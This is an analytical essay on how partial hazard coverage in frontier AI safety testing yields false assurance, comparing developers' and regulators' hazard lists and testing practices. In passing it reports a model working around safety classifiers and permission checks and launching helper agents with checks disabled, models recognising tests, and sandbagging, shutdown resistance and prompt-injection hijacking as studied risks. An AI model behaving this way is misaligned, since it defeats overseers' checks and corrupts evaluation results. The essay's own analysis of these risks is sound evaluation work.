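# False assurance from partial hazard coverage in frontier AI safety testing

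## What partial hazard coverage means

Partial hazard coverage means testing an AI model for some of the ways it could cause serious harm but not others. This is the ordinary state of safety testing for advanced models. In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new model a set of virology tests, with questions about laboratory work on viruses and longer tasks about how somebody might obtain a dangerous one. The model scores poorly, which is the safer result, and the developer announces that the model is safe with respect to weapons. The tests did not cover nerve agents, bacterial toxins or radiological material, so they support a claim about virology but not one about weapons in general.

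The example has to be hypothetical because the strongest models no longer do badly on such tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 0.58 on a virology test where human experts averaged 0.221. But people can still make the mistaken inference for every other hazard, and for weaker models.

### Who tests, and how results reach a release decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments, and this range of uses is a large part of why nobody can test for everything. Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example. Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms: Fable for everybody, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos for organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos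 5.2*, 2026). A test result therefore depends on the configuration tested as well as on the underlying model.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, and outside testers contributed to its risk findings and launch decision. Government institutes also test models, and Britain's AI Security Institute does so both before and after release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 under the institute's old name, its staff judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. Independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test models too. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three jobs for outsiders: running their own evaluations, reviewing the company's methods, and trying the model on real tasks as subject experts.

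Outside testers mostly need the developer's permission to work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a system that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but many safety researchers told reporters that the access fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

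Tests inform release decisions in roughly the following way. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice as starting with experts working out how a harm might come about. Developers then set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back, and test whether the model has reached it. If it has, they add the safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as the Forum describes in a companion report.

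Test results are reported in system cards and risk reports. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report, in Anthropic's usage, covers all the company's models together and estimates the overall level of risk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how the new model changes the risk report's analysis. The description of a test result gets shorter and more general at each of these steps, and the scope of the test is easily lost. Outside checks on the final decision are weak. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's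 decision to accept a risk before release.

### The basic terms

A hazard category is a broad kind of harm a model might cause or enable, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A hazard subdomain is a part of a category that testers can examine separately, such as virology within biological weapons. Results in one subdomain are a poor guide to results in another. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so testers could not tell from a low score in one area how much a model would help in the others. Similarly, when Anthropic had experts probe Mythos 5, the chemists rated its help at or near specialist level, above the biologists' median rating.

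A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what help from the AI. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known weapon. The second concerns a well-resourced team that wants to make a new weapon and would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to the first group but judges that it cannot replace the specialist the second group needs. Reports on whether an AI is dangerous in biology therefore need to specify who would be using it.

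A clean result is a test outcome in which testers found no dangerous capability or behaviour. Coverage is the share of relevant hazards, and of the conditions in which they could arise, that the tests examine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts what is left over in the notation of sets:

$$K_{\text{uncharacterized}} = K_{\text{relevant}} \setminus K_{\text{assessed}}$$

The hazards that remain uncharacterised are the relevant ones that evaluators did not assess. Evaluators know which hazards they assessed, but nobody has a full list of the relevant ones, so nobody can work out which hazards they missed or state coverage as an exact percentage.

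False assurance is more confidence in a model's safety than the tests justify. It is still false even if the model turns out to be harmless in every untested respect, because it depends on whether the evidence justified the confidence. Gaps in testing create uncertainty, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Three ways to leave a gap

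A hazard may be missing from the list because nobody thought of it or because somebody ruled it out of scope, and in either case the results don't show the omission. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation cannot fix this, because a program that searches for weaknesses can cover a fixed list of harms faster and more cheaply than people can but cannot detect that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad draws a parallel with banking. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines in 1993, cryptographers had spent about two decades judging systems by the security of their mathematics. Almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedure, not from flaws in the mathematics.

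Some developers have no stated routine for finding new kinds of hazard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks. It gave one company's framework 0% for open-ended internal testing because the framework described no procedure for identifying new kinds of risk before release. The score reflects only the document, and the company may well do more than it wrote down.

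A hazard may also be on the list but go untested, usually because testing it takes too much time and care. The AI Security Institute says this makes it impractical to run studies comparing people working with and without a model for every domain of concern. Another reason is that the direct test would itself be dangerous. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a working weapon to see whether a model helps, so they test a substitute task and then have to show that it stands in for the real one. This gap is at least visible to a reader who has both the list and the results and can compare them.

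Finally, testers may examine a hazard in conditions unlike real use. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and fairly old open model, on harmful requests from a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. In English, the model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests (9.3%). The exact figure deserves little weight, because another AI model labelled the replies, no native speaker checked them, and the 375 requests are translations of the same 75. But the model gave some unsafe replies in all five languages, and an English-only test would have found none.

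Language is only one such condition. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most assessments look at one model in isolation, while developers increasingly deploy models in complex settings and alongside other models.

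Gaikwad groups missing harms and unfamiliar languages as a "threat-model coverage gap". They are better kept apart because the remedies differ. An unlisted hazard needs somebody with the background to think of it. A hazard that is listed but untested needs money, time or a safe substitute, and an unrealistic test needs a new design. More spending on the existing tests would not help find unlisted hazards and would do little to fix unrealistic tests.

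### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the range of hazards that testers examine. Depth is how well they examine each one, in terms of how many conditions they test, what expertise they bring and how much elicitation they do. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, for example with tools, prompting or extra training.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how the two trade off. Say there are 12 relevant subdomains, and each could arise in 5 different conditions. That makes 60 combinations. One team tests 6 subdomains in a single condition each. It can truthfully report that it examined half the subdomains, yet it has covered 6 of the 60 combinations, or 10%. Another team tests 2 subdomains in 3 conditions each and also covers 10%. The broad team is likelier to notice trouble in an unexpected place, while the narrow team has better grounds for what it says about its two subdomains.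 (The count treats all combinations as equally important, which they never are. It also ignores elicitation, so that a hurried test and a thorough one count the same.)

Evaluators have to make this trade-off under a deadline. The AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers. Light testing is automated, spans many areas and takes a few days, but gives evaluators low confidence that they have found the model's best performance. Standard testing adds manual work and some expert probing over one or two weeks. Elevated testing can take several weeks and includes full expert teams and sometimes studies with human participants. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but if the quick tests miss a capability, the deeper examination that might have found it never takes place. The institute listed false negatives in the lower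 tiers among its open questions.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A test of one is poor evidence about the other, so a clean result on either test can give false assurance.

A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may be unable to do so, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. The difference is crucial when the threat is a malicious person using the model, because that person may find a way round the refusal. Anthropic therefore ran many of its weapons tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

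Loss of control is more a question of propensity, because the model itself would have to take the harmful action. Tests can miss such actions if they are rare. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a tester who tried 500 independent tasks would have about a 5% chance of seeing such behaviour at all. Models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, which further weakens propensity tests. Axios reports that evaluators are trying to work out how a model that recognises a test would behave outside it.

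### Finding a danger and finding none

If a model completes a dangerous task in testing, it has the capability, even if it fails later tests. If it fails the task, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have brought the ability out, or they may have set the wrong task. A failure is therefore much weaker evidence about what the model can do than a success.

Software engineers have long known this. At a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (Buxton and Randell, 1970, *Software Engineering Techniques*). He was overstating it slightly. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that Dijkstra also discussed exceptions, such as a function that accepts only a finite set of inputs, which a programmer can prove correct by trying them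 all.

Frontier models are very far from that exception, because their input can be nearly any text and any test suite is a tiny sample of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production systems, and concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour that testers find is typically a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that when expert probing identifies no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low.

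To claim that a model is safe, a developer needs an argument as well as test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers and regulators can base decisions on it, such as whether to release a model.

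## How evaluators choose which hazards to test first

Evaluators choose which hazards to test long before anyone can use the results in a safety case. Most large developers make this choice in a published safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Amazon and Nvidia. For each hazard it covers, a framework usually sets a capability threshold, regular tests and planned safeguards. Other teams may still examine a hazard that the framework leaves out, but the company can release a model without any test results for that hazard.

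The list also affects what people conclude from the tests. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That reasoning holds only if the list includes every such ability.

### OpenAI's five criteria

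OpenAI has an unusually explicit rule for choosing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on severe risks, divides hazards into tracked categories and research categories. OpenAI measures the tracked ones at every release the policy covers and prepares safeguards for them in advance. To become a tracked category, a hazard must meet all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
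- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using tools such as those available in 2021.
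- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement made the list. (Self-improvement here means that a model speeds up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable.)

A hazard that fails any one of the criteria is not tracked, even if it clearly meets the others. Suppose AI made telephone fraud so cheap that losses came to $300 billion over ten years. That total would count as severe. But banks could refund victims and tighten their checks as the losses mounted, so on a strict reading the harm would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, and OpenAI would not track it.

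Measurability is an odd fit with OpenAI's other four criteria because it concerns the available tests rather than the danger. OpenAI has a practical reason to require it, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. But a hazard without a good test can be just as dangerous, and the requirement by design keeps some of the hazards that evaluators understand least off the tracked list.

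OpenAI can place those hazards in the five research categories of its 2025 policy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Sandbagging means doing worse in a test than in real use. The other two are undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For all five, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on ways to measure the capability and share summaries of its findings where feasible, but it doesn't promise a measurement at each release.

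Unlike the rest, two of these categories, sandbagging and sabotaging safeguards, are included because they make other results less trustworthy, even though they may do no direct harm. If a model deliberately fails a biology test, for example, a problem in a research category produces a clean result in a tracked category. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities. This is sensible, but it depends on evaluators detecting the sandbagging.

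There is a smaller gap within the list of tracked hazards. OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the combined category. A chemical capability could therefore cross the threshold without a chemical test to detect it. This is plausible, since experts rated Mythos 5 more helpful in chemistry than in biology.

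### Biology first, nuclear in classified settings, manipulation after release

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said that the older policy remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI gives very unequal attention to the hazards within these four categories, and explains why.

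OpenAI's new framework puts biology before chemistry because biological threats could be more severe. It gives little further argument, but the 2025 policy adds that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few safeguards against it. Unlike a nerve agent, an infectious agent can spread from person to person, which is a good reason to choose biology if there is time to test only one.

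OpenAI gives two reasons for its treatment of nuclear weapons. The first is that they are hard to make, since a weapon needs fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, so advice from a model removes only some of the obstacles. The second is that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, and OpenAI concludes that nobody can study the matter fully outside a classified setting. Only the first reason gives any reassurance about the model, because the physical obstacles make harm less likely. Secrecy just limits what a company can learn from its own tests.

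Neither reason fits radiological weapons very well. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so its maker needs no fissile material or secret warhead design. But in 2025 OpenAI prioritized nuclear research over radiological research because it judged nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe. Radiological weapons are therefore a lower priority within a category that already gets little testing.

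Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI still trains models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and tests whether they refuse. These tests measure propensity, so they give almost no evidence about what the model could contribute to a weapons programme.

OpenAI argues that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures across the whole system, including monitoring after release, instead of by testing the model beforehand. This argument has some merit because an influence operation depends on false accounts, distribution and timing, and a test in which a model tries to persuade one volunteer leaves most of that out. Monitoring can also detect a campaign that no test designer imagined.

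Monitoring a model after release can't inform the decision to release it. Monitoring also reveals a manipulation campaign only once the campaign has begun, and a developer sees only the part that involves its own systems. OpenAI admits that its approach to assessing manipulation is at an early stage. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and describes three tiers of capability for each, but it has published no such tiers for manipulation.

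### How the lists differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers a narrower set of hazards, with four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. The fourth covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

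Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack or nuclear weapons. According to the version history published by Anthropic (2026), the company added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) development in March 2025, aimed at help for moderately resourced state programmes, but the current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk may explain part of this. It refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and a serious cyberattack could fall well short of that. Anthropic can still apply safeguards where it has no threshold, as it does for cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5.2.

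Anthropic's rule for automated research gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of the fields that matter, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It gives three reasons: AI research probably suits the strengths of current systems, it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields, and rapid progress in AI could quickly bring on all the other threats. Anthropic states this restriction openly, so a careful reader can see that the results don't cover weapons development.

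Google began with a wide range of risks and kept the domains where its early research suggested significant or severe harm was most likely: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for machine-learning research and misalignment. For each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities that would make such harm possible. Google DeepMind (2025) described the aim as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels but only two tracked levels so far, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness.

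Governments choose hazards according to the remits of their testing bodies. When Britain gave the AI Security Institute its current name in February 2025, ministers emphasised security: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also studies autonomous systems and AI's influence on people. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told the institute's American counterpart, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" limits which hazards qualify, much as "measurable" does in OpenAI's criteria. METR has specialised in what AI agents can do on their own, especially in software and AI research.

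Two more lists come from the law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also asks developers to look for others. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

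The table compares the hazards on each list. A "yes" means the hazard is on the list, not that anyone has tested a given model for it.

| List | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Manipulation | Loss of control and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy (2025) | Tracked | Research category | Tracked | Outside the policy | Self-improvement tracked; other parts in research categories |
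| OpenAI, legal framework (2026) | Yes | Yes, threat models unfinished | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes, partly exploratory |
| Anthropic (2026) | Two thresholds | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Two thresholds |
| Google (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | Yes | Not a named focus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI | Yes | Not a named focus | Yes | Not a named focus | Not a named focus |
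| METR | Not a main focus | Not a main focus | Not a main focus | Not a main focus | Main focus |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | No | Evading control |

Evaluators agree most on chemical and biological weapons, which all of them name except METR, a specialist. Their lists differ much more on manipulation and nuclear weapons, which are also hard for a private company to test. We would expect this pattern if ease of testing had shaped the lists along with danger, but it doesn't prove that, because biological weapons could well top every list on severity alone.

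The same word can also stand for different hazards. OpenAI's cyber category largely covers models that help malicious people attack on a larger scale, while the cyber clause in SB 53 covers models that attack without meaningful human oversight. A regulator would learn rather little about the second hazard from a test of how much a model helps a human hacker, but a developer could truthfully call a test for either hazard a "cyber evaluation".

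### How the law brought manipulation back

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as a separate category, with a "Critical" level for a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 the company removed the category, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products in political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

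Critics objected at the time. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking the capability. The objection is partly fair, since society also has to respond to pandemics and cyberattacks, and OpenAI tracks the capabilities behind both. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a stronger justification, because it is difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a model's persuasiveness. But the exclusion then depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for severe harm.

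Five months later, Google made the opposite decision about much the same hazard. In September 2025, it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025).

In May 2026, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's framework for regulators. The European rules are the likely cause, since the EU Code lists harmful manipulation and SB 53 does not, though OpenAI doesn't say which law requires which category. The framework also has a much lower bar for severe harm. It includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the company's own policy sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The framework's main categories include nuclear threats and loss of control, while the company's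 policy leaves nuclear weapons and most of loss of control to research.

Regulation can put a hazard back on a list after a developer has taken it off, but it has been less effective at getting the hazard tested. OpenAI now names and defines manipulation and calls its approach exploratory, but it still prefers monitoring to testing before release. A reader who sees only the four category names could easily assume that OpenAI assesses all four in the same way, and so be falsely assured about manipulation.

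Google's practice suggests that a developer can do more to assess harmful manipulation before release. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about 12 on CBRN and 7 on cybersecurity. The manipulation pages include sections on threat models, elicitation and independent outside testing. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, and Google still labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. Still, the assessment weakens the argument that manipulation has to wait for monitoring after release.

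Anthropic handles the legal lists much as OpenAI does. It says its policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it will use separate documents where the law requires something more or different. This keeps the company's own policy focused on what it thinks matters most, but it also means that no single document need contain every hazard a company claims to manage. In November, METR (2025) published a model framework for developers, drawn mainly from the EU Code and secondarily from sources including SB 53. METR said the framework did not represent what it would recommend if the regulations did not exist. A developer could copy such a template and comply with the law without asking which hazards its own model makes worse.

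### A worked ranking

Lists settle which hazards are eligible for testing. Evaluators with a limited budget still have to decide where to start, and a simple formula makes the considerations explicit:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{probability} \times \text{harm} \times \text{test sensitivity}}{\text{cost}}$$

Probability is the chance that the model poses the hazard, and harm is how bad the result would be if it did. Test sensitivity is the chance that the test detects the hazard if it is present. Multiplied together, they give the expected harm that the test would catch, and dividing by cost gives the catch per unit of money or expert time. (This assumes that the developer acts on what it finds and that acting prevents the harm.)

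The numbers in this example are invented. Hazard A has a 5% probability and a harm of 1,000 units, so its expected harm is 50. A test with a sensitivity of 0.8 would catch 40 of those units at a cost of 10, for a score of 40/10 = 4. Hazard B has a 2% probability and a harm of 5,000 units, so its expected harm is 100, twice as large. But its test has a sensitivity of only 0.1, so it would catch 10 units at a cost of 50, for a score of 10/50 = 0.2.

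A therefore scores 20 times higher than B despite being half as dangerous, entirely because its test is eight times as sensitive and costs a fifth as much. The score ranks tests, and reading it as a ranking of hazards would be a bad mistake. If the evaluators test A and stop, they leave 100 of the 150 units of expected harm untested.

The probabilities are guesses. That hardly matters in this example, because B's probability would have to be 40% instead of 2% for the two scores to be equal. But estimates for hazards that nobody has seen before could easily be wrong by that much. A ranking deserves no weight if it depends on a guess being accurate to within a factor of two.

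Even by score alone, an evaluator should switch from A to B after two runs of A's test. One run would miss the hazard one time in five, leaving 10 units of expected harm uncaught. If each run's misses were independent, a second run would catch 8 of those units, for a score of 0.8, and a third would score only 0.16, less than B's 0.2. In practice, repeated runs tend to miss the same things, so the time to switch would come sooner.

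OpenAI's criteria use some of the same quantities but combine them differently. Plausibility relates to probability, severity to harm, and measurability to sensitivity. A poor test lowers a hazard's score in the formula, but under the criteria it can keep the hazard off the tracked list. B would probably become a research category, so it would not be tested at each release.

### The worst hazard or the most tractable one

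The argument for testing the worst hazard first is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A developer that overlooks a model's skill at ordinary fraud can add safeguards when the fraud appears, but if it overlooks a model's ability to help make a pandemic agent, the first evidence might be an outbreak. An average of probability and harm doesn't fully capture this difference, which is presumably why OpenAI has a separate criterion for irremediable harm.

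However, the most severe hazards often have the weakest tests. B's test would miss the hazard nine times out of ten, so evaluators who spent 50 units on it would most likely get a clean result, almost as often with the hazard present as without it. They would learn very little, but the result might look as reassuring in a system card as a clean result from a good test. For a hazard like this, saying "we did not test it" may be safer than running a weak test.

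An advantage of testing tractable hazards is that the results can lead to action. Cybersecurity was a tracked category with a defined threshold when OpenAI developed its Astra model. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, the higher of the policy's two thresholds. As OpenAI describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this evidence and a recent security incident led it to pause part of its training for two weeks, keep its largest planned training run on hold and put stricter controls on work with Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had kept cyber as a research category, it might still have noticed the danger, but it would have had no agreed threshold for judging the model.

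Anthropic has a better reason than tractability alone for testing first whether models can speed up AI research. If faster AI research would bring on the other threats, this test gives early warning of several hazards at once. But a model might become useful for weapons development before it could speed up AI research very much, and the test would then give no warning.

Always starting with the most tractable hazards is a problem because tractability depends partly on earlier choices. Hazard B's low score largely reflects past spending, though it can be mistaken for a property of the hazard itself. If researchers raised the sensitivity of B's test from 0.1 to 0.8, its score would rise from 0.2 to 1.6. If they also cut the cost from 50 to 20, the score would reach 4 and tie with A. But if evaluators allocate research money according to today's scores, nobody makes those improvements and B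 stays at the bottom of the list.

Tractability also depends on who does the testing. A nuclear evaluation that OpenAI cannot run may be feasible for a government laboratory with cleared staff. Dividing the work like this makes sense, so long as somebody checks that every hazard is assigned to a tester. Otherwise, a developer may leave nuclear testing to the government while the government concentrates on cyber and biology, each assuming that the other is doing the nuclear testing.

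A reasonable compromise is to allocate most of the testing budget by score and reserve a fixed part for building tests of severe hazards that score badly. OpenAI's research categories are an attempt at something like this, but the company has set no deadline for them. It explained its difficulty with nuclear weapons in April 2025, and thirteen months later it gave the same reasons in nearly the same words. Classified work may have advanced since then, but outsiders can see no progress toward a test.

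## How the choice of tests skews the picture of risk

Nuclear weapons are only one of the hazards that are listed but have no published test result. Hazards tend to drop out for the same few reasons, such as being slow or awkward to test, so a reader can't treat the tested ones as a random sample and assume that the rest are about as bad.

Suppose a model could be dangerous in any of 20 ways and is dangerous in 5. Evaluators run perfect tests for 8 of the 20 and find 1 danger. A reader who scales up from 1 in 8 would estimate 2.5 dangers in total, and so expect 1.5 more among the 12 untested hazards. There are actually 4. The whole error comes from the choice of hazards to test, since the tests made no mistakes.

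### How hazards drop off the list

Most public safety tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers run on many models to compare their scores. To build one, a team has to write many cases, decide what counts as a failure and find an easy way to score the answers. Social bias suits this format quite well, but manipulation over months of conversation doesn't, so teams tend to skip it or test only the small part that fits into one question. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that about 68% used isolated, single exchanges with the model, 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail scores, and 89% used fixed data. In their view, current prompts mostly target well-understood problems and favour ease of measurement.

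Developers' frameworks concentrate on severe harm, so they leave out lesser hazards too. This is deliberate and mostly sensible, but a developer who applies the severity threshold to one hazard at a time can miss a large combined risk. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths and 12 separate hazards could each plausibly cause 200 (these numbers are invented). Together they could cause 2,400 deaths, yet none of them meets the threshold. OpenAI's severity criterion works hazard by hazard. The threshold also makes the remaining hazards more severe than average, which suits a reader who cares only about catastrophe but misleads one who takes the results as a verdict on the model's overall safety.

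Secrecy prevents some of the remaining tests. OpenAI's difficulty with nuclear weapons is that the key knowledge is classified, but in other cases the test material itself has to stay secret. Axios reports that someone asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying details of such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, even 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had written a test. Details of published flaws are free, but they may already be in a model's training data.

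Experts are also scarce, so if quick tests come first, as they did in the AI Security Institute's pilot scheme, specialists may never examine a hazard that only they would notice.

Evaluators also reuse old benchmarks, which are already written and come with earlier scores for comparison. This becomes a problem when they stretch an old test to cover a new hazard. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) criticises other evaluators for over-relying on existing datasets, but takes four of the five tests in its own risky autonomy category from earlier work. One of the four is GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, which it uses to test "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a model whose work people can't easily check. Answers to GPQA questions are hard to check, but producing them mostly requires knowing science, and a model's score doesn't show whether it would take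 advantage of weak supervision.

Reusing tests also leads developers to fix what evaluators keep testing, an effect I think people underrate. Tong and colleagues suggest that models do well on basic content safety because it is the oldest and most closely examined area, and developers have accounted for its risks in their training data and defences. If that is right, good results on the hazards with the longest record of them are among the worst guides to how models handle other hazards. Amin Karbasi of Cisco raised another possibility, telling Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

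### What developers and deadlines leave out

The developer usually decides which of the available tests to run. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's 2025 policy requires. They found that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the safety advisory group and is responsible for resourcing the evaluations. That person can also make decisions without the group, though the board's safety committee can review those decisions and the board can reverse them.

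Outside testers are only partly independent of developers. Companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. A tester who wants access to the next model has a reason not to insist on the test the developer least wants.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs 10 tests, gets 7 clean results and 3 worrying ones, and publishes only the 7 clean ones. Every published result is true, but readers see a perfect record. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because they don't see the results that developers withhold.

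A developer could create much the same impression without cheating, just by choosing a favourable benchmark. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools such as email. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful request. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the data it reads. On a scale where 1 is the least safe, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.04 and 0.06 on AgentHarm, among the best results, but both scored 1.00 on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm (0.74) and the best on AgentDojo (0.40).

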